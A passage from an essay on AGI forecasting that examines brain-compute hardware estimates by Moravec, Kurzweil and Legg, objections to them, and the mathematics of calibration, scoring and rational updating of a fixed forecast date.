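In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than most of the brain and robot-vision programs did a similar job. He estimated that the retina processes about a million image points ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina should therefore take a billion instructions a second (1,000,000 × 10 × 100). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 10^14, or 100 trillion, instructions a second.

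He checked this figure against chess. He rated the special chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as strange as chess. This is weak support because nobody has measured that fraction, and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

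Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose 100-fold over about 25 years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 a second. By the mid-1980s he was scaling up from the retina by number of neurons, which gave 10^13. For his 1998 book he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

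Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection. He got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, which he called conservatively high. In 2005 he used 10^16 for a simulation that reproduced what each region of the brain does, and about 10^19 for one that reproduced the important details of every neuron and connection.

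These figures range from 10^12 to 10^19, a ten-million-fold difference, and all of them come from two people who broadly agreed. In his 1993 paper, Vinge described a wider disagreement at a 1992 workshop. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030. A minority thought that a single neuron might do far more computing than people generally believed, and that the computers of the time could be ten billion times too weak. Vinge conceded that in that case the singularity might never come.

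Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, yet both expected cheap hardware to match the brain at about the same time, Kurzweil around 2023 and Moravec in the 2020s. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's curve counts the simple operations that a neural network performs at each connection, which he assumed would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. This assumed discount cancels most of the difference between the two estimates.

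### From a brain estimate to a year

Kurzweil's date for the hardware can be reproduced from three numbers. On his curve, $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10^9 calculations a second in 2000. He estimated that the brain does 2 × 10^16, about 8 million times as many. Closing that gap takes about 23 doublings (2^23 is about 8.4 million), so at one doubling a year $1,000 buys a brain's worth of calculation in about 2023.

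If the brain estimate is 100 times too low, the computer needs another 6.6 doublings, and the date moves to about 2030. An estimate 100 times too high moves it to about 2016. Kurzweil made the same point in 2001, when he put the effect of such an error at about six years. The table repeats the calculation for slower doubling.

| The brain's calculations per second | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
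|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^14 (100 times lower) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil's estimate) | 2023 | 2034 | 2046 |
| 2 × 10^18 (100 times higher) | 2030 | 2044 | 2059 |

Kurzweil's date for when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain depends more on the doubling time than on the brain estimate. Lengthening the doubling time from twelve months to eighteen, roughly what happened, delays the date by eleven years. Underestimating the brain's computing power 100-fold delays it by less than seven years at his twelve-month rate. With the eighteen-month doubling time and a brain estimate near Moravec's, the date is 2024, about when the hardware did arrive.

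The calculation also helps explain why the dates moved so little for so long. Almost no discovery about the brain could have changed Kurzweil's 2029 by much. If a neuroscientist had proved in 2005 that the brain does ten times more computation than Kurzweil thought, his date would have been only about three years later.

Kurzweil's 2029 allows six years after his hardware date to develop the software. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, found no good basis for such allowances, and every one he had seen looked like a gut feeling. He placed very little weight on extrapolations from the brain, partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody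 could build a tiny robot that fended for itself outdoors as a bee does.

### Legg's forecasts of computing power

Legg published his own hardware forecast in 2009. He plotted the fastest computers of the previous fifty years by their LINPACK scores, which measure how many floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) a machine achieves when solving a large set of linear equations. He predicted that the fastest machines would reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed somewhat after 2020.

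The TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers twice a year, uses the same measure. Japan's Fugaku led the list in November 2020 with a score of 4.4 × 10^17, a little under half of what Legg had predicted. The American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. Legg's prediction was very good for an eleven-year forecast of something that grew more than 200-fold in that time.

His forecast for 2030 is doing badly by that measure. In November 2025 the fastest machine was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with a score of 1.8 × 10^18. Reaching 10^20 would take a machine 55 times faster, and the top score had risen by less than two-thirds since Frontier took first place.

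However, Elon Musk's company xAI built a machine of about 10^20 operations a second in 2024, six years early, if one counts operations the way AI companies usually do. It installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in its Colossus data centre in Memphis, each of which can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic.

The difference comes mostly from precision. LINPACK requires 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits, because small errors build up when a computer solves millions of equations. Neural networks tolerate much rougher numbers, and Nvidia designs its chips for this. An H100 is about thirty times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than in standard 64-bit arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, Colossus had a theoretical peak of only a few times 10^18 operations per second in 2024. LINPACK also measures the speed a machine achieves on a real problem, whereas companies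 usually quote a maximum that no real program reaches.

Legg's second forecast will probably fail by the measure he named, LINPACK. But low-precision arithmetic is what matters for AI, and by that measure he was too cautious.

He was less accurate about desktop computers. In a London talk two months before the blog post, he assumed that desktops capable of 10^15 operations a second would be widely available by the early 2020s (Wood 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*). A desktop with two RTX 4090 cards does about a sixth of that in 32-bit arithmetic, the kind he meant when he quoted graphics card speeds in 2009, and few people owned even one such card.

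### Where the algorithms would come from

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil wrote that speed alone would not make a computer intelligent. In *The Singularity*, an interview published by Edge, he said that most observers accepted his hardware forecast and that the controversy was about software.

Kurzweil thought the best way to get the software was to copy the brain. Researchers could freeze a brain just before or soon after death and scan it in very thin slices. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through a living person's capillaries and record every connection from close by. Engineers would not need to copy each connection, because the brain repeats its patterns a great deal. As evidence, he pointed to a working model of part of the human hearing system that the engineer Lloyd Watts had built from studies of particular types of neuron.

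Kurzweil expected complete and highly detailed maps of the human brain in the 2020s, but brain scanning has fallen far behind that schedule. In 2024 researchers published the full wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. No one has built blood-cell-sized robots that can scan a brain.

In the same essay, Kurzweil also described another approach. Engineers would train massively parallel neural networks, and by the 2010s computers would be able to read and understand documents. People could then have them read all the world's literature. His date for the reading was about ten years too early, but this is a fair outline of how companies now build large language models. He presented it as one possibility among several and called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario".

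Moravec expected software to keep improving with hardware because it always had. With a million instructions a second, a vision program could track a white line, and with 100 million, it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text or transcribed speech had also improved as their authors got faster machines. He noticed that the best programs on slow computers were carefully written by hand, while the best ones on fast computers learned from examples. He expected large computers at a factory to process huge training sets and copy the results into many smaller machines, which is how the AI industry works today.

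But Moravec also thought that researchers would have to wait for cheap hardware. He saw no reason to use a rare $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. For a while, the TOP500 list supported his view. The fastest supercomputers passed his brain estimate in 2005 and Kurzweil's in 2013, and no human-level AI followed. "Soon" has therefore meant more than twenty years after the first fast enough machine by Moravec's estimate, and more than thirteen by Kurzweil's.

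Legg expected neuroscience to narrow the search without supplying a complete blueprint. In 2009 he thought that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would still help, since they speed up the search and let a less efficient algorithm succeed. He divided the problem into two parts:

- **Reinforcement learning**, in which an animal or a program learns from rewards. Neuroscientists had found that the brain does something very like a standard computer method called temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction of future reward by the next one. Leading researchers told Legg they would understand this system within ten years.
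- **The cortex**, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles perception, language and planning. He expected neuroscientists to be of little use here for at least five years. He guessed instead that within ten years researchers in machine learning would develop models of sequences good enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI, and he named several candidate methods, including deep belief networks, which are stacks of simple networks that each learn to model the layer below.

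In the London talk he combined the two, predicting that many groups would be working on brain-like designs by the early 2020s and that those with promising results would get access to the largest supercomputers.

Much of this came true in a different form. Deep belief networks had fallen out of use by the mid-2010s. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network that models long sequences well, and by 2019 OpenAI was using it to generate paragraphs of plausible text. Legg was roughly right about when powerful sequence models would arrive, although none of his candidates produced them. Reinforcement learning also became important, but engineers took it mainly from computer science rather than from new discoveries about the brain.

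Combining the parts took longer than Legg expected. The proto-AGI that he had predicted for 2019 arrived, at best, with Gato in 2022.

In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Legg gave a simpler version of the argument, which he traced to reading Kurzweil. He had expected computing power and the quantity of data to grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and find them. He had also expected that in the 2020s it would become possible to train a machine on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

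For text, this happened on time. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in twenty years. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Computing power reached a similar point soon afterwards. By Kurzweil's estimate, a brain does about 2 × 10^25 calculations in thirty years, and the research group Epoch AI puts the computing used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, at about the same figure. GPT-4 was well short of minimal AGI, so matching thirty years of a brain's calculation was not enough. The word counts also leave out the enormous amount a child takes in through its eyes and hands.

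Legg's 2023 version of the argument is harder to prove wrong than his 2009 one, because it names no method and any scalable algorithm would confirm it. He was also describing his early reasoning more than twenty years later, when he knew that training on huge amounts of text had worked. The 2009 post has a good deal about computing power and neuroscience but almost nothing about data.

### Three objections

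Kapor, who took the other side of Kurzweil's bet, argued in 2002 that human intelligence depends on having a body, feelings and a life among other people, and that much of what people know comes from experience and never gets into books. He thought a machine without that experience might do very well on tests of fact, but a clever judge would expose it by asking about ordinary human life.

Kurzweil partly agreed. He had written the year before that many, if not most, of our goals concern our bodies, and that a disembodied mind "will quickly get depressed". He expected engineers to give machines bodies, some of them in virtual reality. He also thought that machines would learn a lot about human life by reading.

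So far, machines have learned more from text than Kapor expected. The models in Jones and Bergen's experiments had no bodies, yet judges took several of them for human after five or fifteen minutes. People have written a vast amount about being hungry, embarrassed or in love, and a machine can imitate what they wrote. Kapor's argument is stronger as an explanation of what remains difficult. Robots still lag far behind language models, and no one has yet run the test he had in mind, a two-hour interview by a hostile judge.

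Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later set up a brain-research institute, thought the software would take much longer than Kurzweil allowed. Allen and Greaves (2011) describe a "complexity brake" in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so understanding doesn't speed up the way computer chips do. Important breakthroughs come irregularly, and later discoveries can force scientists to rethink what they thought was settled.

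According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen argued that the software for human-level AI must come from a detailed understanding of the brain, a copy of a brain, or something equivalent that people build from scratch, and he thought all of these unlikely by 2045. He thought copying would fail because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes his comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone. AI Impacts objects that Allen measured neither the speed of progress nor the distance left to cover, so his argument can't rule out any particular year.

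*Kurzweil Responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had written to answer this kind of criticism. Kurzweil had already argued in the 2001 essay that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that, without its many repetitions, the genome holds only about 100 million bytes of design for the brain, about as much as Microsoft Word at the time. This is a good reply to the claim that the brain is too complex to describe, but a poor one to the claim that it is too hard to understand, since a short program can take a very long time to discover.

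Allen appears to have been right about the brain, since neuroscience did not accelerate as Kurzweil's forecast required. But he appears to have been wrong that building intelligence from scratch would require a scientific theory of it, because engineers did without one by training networks whose workings they don't fully understand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and rejects the use of brain estimates altogether. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, so a forecast based on it alone gives us very little information. The computing power AGI requires falls as knowledge grows, and at some point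 it will meet the rising amount available, but we can't work out when from an estimate of the brain's computing power.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use calculations just as differently, and that we overlook this because we know less about it.

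Carl Shulman, who had challenged Legg's 90% range in 2009, defended the hardware argument in the comments. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so hardware probably explained more of the progress and deserved the most attention in a forecast, alongside labour and time. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether chatbots like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware. Mark Xu answered that every algorithm stops improving beyond a certain amount of computing power, and that new algorithms matter largely because they can use more of it.

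Chess offers some evidence for both sides. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, reported a comparison between modern programs and Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern software would have won that tournament with about 50 times less spending on computing than Fritz needed, and modern hardware with far more than 1,000 times less. But no realistic amount of hardware would have brought the old software up to the standard of 2015.

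The electricity example is unfair in one respect. More watts don't by themselves make a program more capable, whereas AI systems have improved for decades as their builders used more computing, so hardware belongs in a forecast. But that improvement doesn't show that the brain's figure marks the point where AGI appears, and Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on this point. If the figure were a reliable marker, something should have happened in 2005 or 2013.

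### If the date is right and the route is wrong

If a system passed Legg's test for minimal AGI in 2028 and a machine won Kurzweil's bet in 2029, both dates would be right. But no robots would have scanned anyone's brain, and $1,000 would still not buy the computing power Kurzweil expected it to buy in 2023. The systems would be networks that companies had trained on text in data centres costing billions of dollars.

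A dollar bought about one-fiftieth as much computing as Kurzweil predicted, which by itself would have delayed his hardware date by about eight years at the actual rate of growth. But companies were willing to spend far more than he or Moravec allowed for, which would have partly offset the delay. Moravec thought $20 million was too much to spend on an artificial mind, while 100,000 H100s cost more than $2 billion. If prices had fallen as Kurzweil expected and companies had still spent this much, his reasoning would have pointed to a much earlier year.

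Legg would deserve more credit for his reasoning than Kurzweil. He wrote in 2009 that more computing power would help people find algorithms and let them use inefficient ones. That remained true even though nobody had yet invented the algorithm that eventually succeeded. Kurzweil foresaw machines that learned by reading, but he expected more from brain scans.

Neither man had a way to work out how long the search would take. Kurzweil allowed six years between the arrival of the hardware and human-level AI. A forecaster who used the same curve and brain estimate but allowed twenty years would have named 2043, and nothing known in 1999 could have shown which forecast was right.

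## When a date that never changes can be well calibrated

Kurzweil's and Legg's dates both rested partly on judgement. The usual way to check a forecaster's judgement is to measure her calibration, which is how closely the probabilities she states match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

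A date given without a probability can't be well or badly calibrated. If a machine first passes Kurzweil's test in 2031, nobody will be able to say whether he was overconfident or unlucky, because his 2029 could have meant a 40% chance of success by then or a 95% chance. Calibration can be checked when a forecaster gives enough dates and says what probability each one represents. If she names 100 dates and calls each one a median, about half of the events should happen by their dates, and 90 on time would be as much a sign of poor calibration as 10.

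### Scoring a set of probabilities

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Scoring rules reward forecasters for being informative as well as calibrated. One of the most common is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The best score is 0, for a probability of 100%, and the score falls as the probability gets smaller.

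Suppose Ana and Ben forecast when a new railway line will open.

| The line opens in | Ana's probability | Ana's score | Ben's probability | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | −1.61 | 5% | −3.00 |
| 2028 | 50% | −0.69 | 90% | −0.11 |
| 2029 or later | 30% | −1.20 | 5% | −3.00 |

Ben beats Ana by about 0.6 if the line opens in 2028, and otherwise loses to her by 1.4 or 1.8. If Ana copied his forecast without sharing his confidence, she should expect, by her own probabilities, to score −1.55 on average, compared with −1.03 for her honest forecast. Someone who said "2028" and meant it literally would give that year 100% and every other year nothing, and would score 0 if the line opened in 2028 and minus infinity otherwise.

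Anyone can score Legg's answers in the 2011 interview the same way. In effect, he gave 10% to the years up to 2018, 40% to 2019–2028, 40% to 2029–2050 and 10% to everything later. He will score −0.92 whether human-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2045. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each period 25% would score −1.39.

Legg's later forecast, a 50% chance by 2028, scores −0.69 whether or not AGI arrives by then. He took a small risk by raising it to 65%, because he will now score −0.43 if AGI arrives in time and −1.05 if it doesn't.

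AGI will arrive only once, so a forecaster's date for it can be scored only once, and one score shows very little about a forecaster. A good record on other questions doesn't solve this problem. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) averaged its members' estimates and got a median of 2041 for AGI, with a 90% chance by 2164. It warned that its track record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within twelve months. Nobody has a measured calibration record for twenty-year forecasts of anything much like AGI.

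### The argument that a fixed date must be irrational

Without a record to check, a critic can still object to the way a forecaster changes his mind, or doesn't. Applied to Legg, the objection goes like this:

1. Between 2009 and 2025 a great deal of evidence arrived about when to expect AGI.
2. Evidence changes a rational person's beliefs.
3. Legg's date did not change.
4. Therefore Legg ignored the evidence.

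The first premise is hard to deny. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Every year that ended without AGI was evidence too. Other people's forecasts changed, including those of the AI researchers whose survey answers 80,000 Hours collected.

In March 2024, Legg repeated his 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and said that models could blurt out an answer but could not yet plan, criticise their own reasoning and try again (ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024)). By the end of that year, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In December 2025, Legg's median was still 2028.

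The third premise is true only of the year, since the rest of Legg's distribution widened a good deal between 2009 and 2011.

The argument fails at its second premise. Evidence changes a rational person's probabilities as a whole, but it need not change any particular summary of them. For example, someone whose train leaves ten minutes late and then runs faster than usual may still expect to arrive at noon.

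The same thing can happen to a median. Suppose that in January 2020 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2023, a 40% chance from 2024 to 2028 and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. Her median is the end of 2028. Four years pass without AGI, so she has to drop the first 10% and rescale the rest. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2028 falls from 50% to 44%, which moves her median past 2028.

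She has also seen what AI systems learned to do in those four years. If that progress was 1.25 times as probable in a world where AGI arrives by 2028 as in a world where it doesn't, her chance goes back up to exactly 50%. A likelihood ratio of 1.25 is only weak evidence. She has taken everything into account, and her date is the same as before.

Progress should change a forecast less if the forecaster already expected it. In the same March 2024 talk, Legg said he thought models would soon learn to reason in the way he described, so he had mostly allowed for the arrival of o1.

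Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. People who had expected slow progress had good reason to bring their dates forward, but those who had expected roughly what happened had much less reason to change theirs.

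Unlike Legg, Demis Hassabis changed his forecast. According to Tom's Guide, he said in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years away, suggested in May 2026 that it might come around 2030, and by October was saying 2028 or 2029. He worked at the same company as Legg and saw much of the same evidence, but he started with a later date and ended up close to Legg's. One would expect this if Legg's estimate had been better all along, but also if Legg had picked a lucky year and stopped paying attention.

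### The no-drift rule

A rational forecaster can't predict which way her next change of mind will go. If she knew that she would be at 60% next month, she would already have whatever reason made 60% correct, so she should be at 60% today. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests whether AI agents revise their beliefs rationally, uses the same rule. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. If pₜ is the forecaster's probability now and pₜ₊₁ is her probability after the next piece of news, then:

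E[pₜ₊₁ | everything she knows now] = pₜ

Suppose she puts the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% and expects the results of an important test next month. She thinks there is a 40% chance of a strong result, which would raise her estimate to 65%, and a 60% chance of a weak one, which would lower it to 40%. Either result will change her estimate, but the average she expects after the test is 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%, the same as her estimate now.

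Hassabis told his interviewer that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Two revisions in the same direction are not suspicious, since two coin tosses match half the time. He would break the rule only if he expected to keep moving his date earlier, because then he should name the earlier date immediately.

Expecting no change on average only partly defends Legg for keeping his forecast, because the average includes the possibility that AGI arrives. The forecaster who started at 50% in 2020 had a 10% chance of going to 100% by the end of 2023, because AGI might have come by then. If AGI didn't come and she learned nothing else, she would drop to 44%, and 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.4% comes to 50%. So among forecasters who are still waiting, the probability should fall on average. Staying at 50% for years without AGI takes a steady supply of better-than-expected news, unless the forecaster gave the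 early years almost no chance.

A date that keeps slipping, like the ones Charles Platt mocked, can therefore be just as rational as one that stays fixed. Someone who thinks AGI has the same 2.3% chance of arriving every year should always put the median thirty years away.

### How much a belief should move

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin used the no-drift rule, which concerns the direction of changes in a forecast, to derive a rule about their size. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They proved that a rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

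The proof takes a line of algebra. If someone moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The average value of q is p under the no-drift rule, so the right-hand side averages zero. In the test-result example, the expected movement is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015, and the uncertainty falls on average by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.235.

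Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads is 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50%, and the second toss moves it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

No uncertainty remains once the question has an answer, so the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 50% should add up to 0.25 on average, however the evidence arrives. Legg's move from 50% to 65% contributes 0.15², or 0.0225, which is 9% of that total.

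Legg's small total so far doesn't show that he has moved too little, because the expected 0.25 includes the final step, when the forecaster learns the answer. Someone who stayed at 50% until the last day would then move 50 points up or down, and 0.5² is 0.25. At 65%, Legg's remaining uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, and adding the 0.0225 from his movement so far gives 0.25 again. If he stays at 65% until the outcome is known, his total will be 0.145 if AGI arrives in time and 0.445 if it doesn't.

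A move that starts at 50% cannot count against a forecaster by this measure, because 2p − 1 is zero there. If Legg had jumped to 95% for no reason, his movement would have been 0.2025 and his remaining uncertainty 0.0475, which also add up to 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge this limitation. Their test can therefore hardly count against Legg's record, which is seventeen years at one date followed by a single step away from 50%.

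They also prove that a single forecast can't be faulted for moving too little. Their example is a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, with a tiny chance of one each day. If he gets through the campaign without one, an observer's probability that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in very small steps. Fifty steps of one percentage point each give a total movement of only 0.005, even though the observer updated correctly throughout.

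Too much movement is easier to detect than too little. If a forecast starts at 50%, total movement above 2.69 would let a statistician reject, with 95% confidence, the hypothesis that the forecaster is rational. Augenblick and Rabin's numerical work suggests that the true threshold is about 1.31.

A statistician needs many forecasts to detect too little movement, so Legg's single forecast isn't enough. With twenty forecasts that start at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's strictest test cannot reject even zero movement. With 200, the expected total movement is about 50, and the test would reject a total below 14.6. A more sensitive version requires an expected total movement of at least 3, or about twelve forecasts that start at 50%.

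When they applied the sensitive version to real people, they found the opposite fault. More than 3,000 volunteers had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, revising their probabilities as often as they liked. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. One more year without AGI is weak evidence, so leaving a date alone after a quiet year may be wiser than what most people do. If Legg made a mistake, it more likely came at a big moment, such as the release of ChatGPT.

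### "By" 2028 and "before" 2028

The figure of 0.0225 depends on Inc. Russia's assumption that Legg's old and new probabilities share a deadline. If his "by 2028" included all of that year, his old forecast gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a smaller chance by the end of 2027.

Suppose that in mid-September 2026 Legg thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in each following month if it hadn't already. A 50% chance by the end of 2028 then implies about a 32% chance by the end of 2027. His probability would therefore have risen by 33 points in ten weeks, and the movement would be about 0.107, nearly five times as large.

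The measure also gives a different result, because the move no longer starts at 50%. Legg's uncertainty would have risen slightly, from 0.219 to 0.2275, since 65% is closer to 50% than 32% is. He would have changed his mind a good deal without becoming more certain, which counts as excess movement, but far too little to show that he was irrational.

The event may have changed as well. The 50% was for minimal AGI, while Inc. Russia wrote only "AGI". If Legg meant something harder to achieve than minimal AGI, his forecast moved even further.

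### Two forecasters who always say 2028

Suppose Ines and Otto each wrote every January from 2010 to 2026 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Each year, Ines read the research, weighed that year's successes and failures, and reached the same answer. Otto copied out his 2010 forecast without looking at any new evidence.

Anyone who sees only their January statements can never tell them apart. Their logarithmic scores and movement will be the same. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who ignores evidence has the same beliefs as a rational person who never received it, so their test can't detect that Otto ignores evidence.

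Otto could even be well calibrated, at least at first. Suppose he wrote 100 such cards about unrelated inventions, and his starting probabilities were as good as those of the forecaster who began in 2020. Ten of the inventions would arrive early and forty more by their dates, so the 50% on each card would have been right on the day he wrote it. But once the first ten had arrived, only forty of the remaining ninety would come on time, and Otto would still be saying 50% when he should be saying 44%. Ines would have lowered her probability for inventions that were going badly and raised it for those that were going well. Over 100 inventions her scores would be clearly better than his, but a single event would not allow that comparison.

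It is also unlikely that Ines would repeat the same date for so long. Suppose she has an 80% chance each January of ending up with the same date as the year before. Her chance of doing so sixteen times in a row is about 3%, while Otto is certain to. A listener who at first thought people like Ines were ten times as common as people like Otto should, by 2026, think someone who has kept the same date is about 3.5 times as likely to be like Otto as like Ines. The reply to the critic's argument shows that a rational person can keep the same date for many years, but not that most people who do so are rational.

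The 80% is a guess, and probably a generous one. For a stated mean year, Augenblick and Rabin's rule is that the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in the variance. The log-normal curve that fits Legg's 2009 figures has a variance of about 42 squared years. If Ines had started with that curve and evidence had arrived evenly over eighteen years, her mean would typically have moved by about a year and a half every year. But evidence arrives unevenly, and a forecaster might learn little for a decade and a great deal in the next three years. Legg has also given his date at irregular intervals and in round numbers, so he has had fewer chances to show a change than someone who reported every January to the nearest month.

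The quickest way to tell Ines from Otto is to ask about something other than 2028. Ines could say how likely AGI is by 2035, how that has changed since last year, and which results surprised her. In August 2025, for example, ryan_greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* what he had learned from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. He had seen fairly good arguments that systems might reach eight-hour tasks by then. They hadn't, but the length was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Progress was faster than the old trend but slower than a leap, so a forecaster who had given some weight to both could have ended up with the date she started with, and readers could have checked her reasoning.

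Legg gave some detail of this kind in 2009 and 2011, but from 2023 he usually gave a single 50%, which Otto could also have given. Otto would not have gone to 65% in November 2026, so Legg must have been responding to something by then. That doesn't show he had responded to earlier evidence, because someone who had ignored small pieces of evidence for fifteen years might still have noticed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

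## What years without AGI should have done to Legg's forecast

The numbers Legg published in December 2009 are enough to work out what his forecast should have become if he had learned nothing afterwards except that AGI hadn't arrived. His later statements were more optimistic than that, and the difference shows how much encouraging evidence he must have thought he had seen.

### Searching a desk for a letter

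*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) uses a lost letter to explain how an unsuccessful wait should change a belief. Your assistant puts your letters in your desk 80% of the time, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. You open the drawers one by one and find nothing.

After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk at all has dropped from 80% to 67%. After seven it is 33%. Yet the chance that the next drawer holds the letter has gone up, from 10% at the start to 17% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven. If L is the starting chance that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number you have found empty, then:

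- chance that the letter is in the desk = L(n − i)/(n − iL)
- chance that it is in the next drawer = L/(n − iL)

Each year that passes without AGI lowers the chance that it will arrive before a particular deadline, because fewer years are left in which it could happen. The chance that it will arrive in the coming year can rise at the same time.

*An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), an online discussion, applied the same reasoning to whether AI would ever surpass people. It imagined someone 90% sure that it would. If she thought every year from 2000 to 2100 equally likely, she should still be about 73% sure in 2070 if it hadn't happened by then. If she had made a narrower forecast, around 2050 give or take ten years, she should be only 17% sure.

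Legg's curve differs in treating AGI as certain to arrive eventually, because a log-normal curve adds up to 100%. Falk and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. As he smashes busts without finding it, he remains sure and only changes where he expects to find it. Similarly, years without AGI can only move Legg's forecast later, without making AGI's eventual arrival less certain.

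### The 2009 forecast, year by year

Legg's forecast had a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. If years are counted from January 2010, the log-normal curve that fits both has a centre μ of 2.830 and a spread σ of 0.349, and its median falls in December 2026.

The probability that AGI arrives within t years is F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard table of the bell curve. The end of 2028 is 19 years after January 2010, and F(19) is 62.9%. (The chance of arrival before 2028 began is lower, 56.9%.) To update the forecast, remove the years that have passed and rescale the rest:

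P(AGI by year X, given none so far) = [F(X) − F(now)] / [1 − F(now)]

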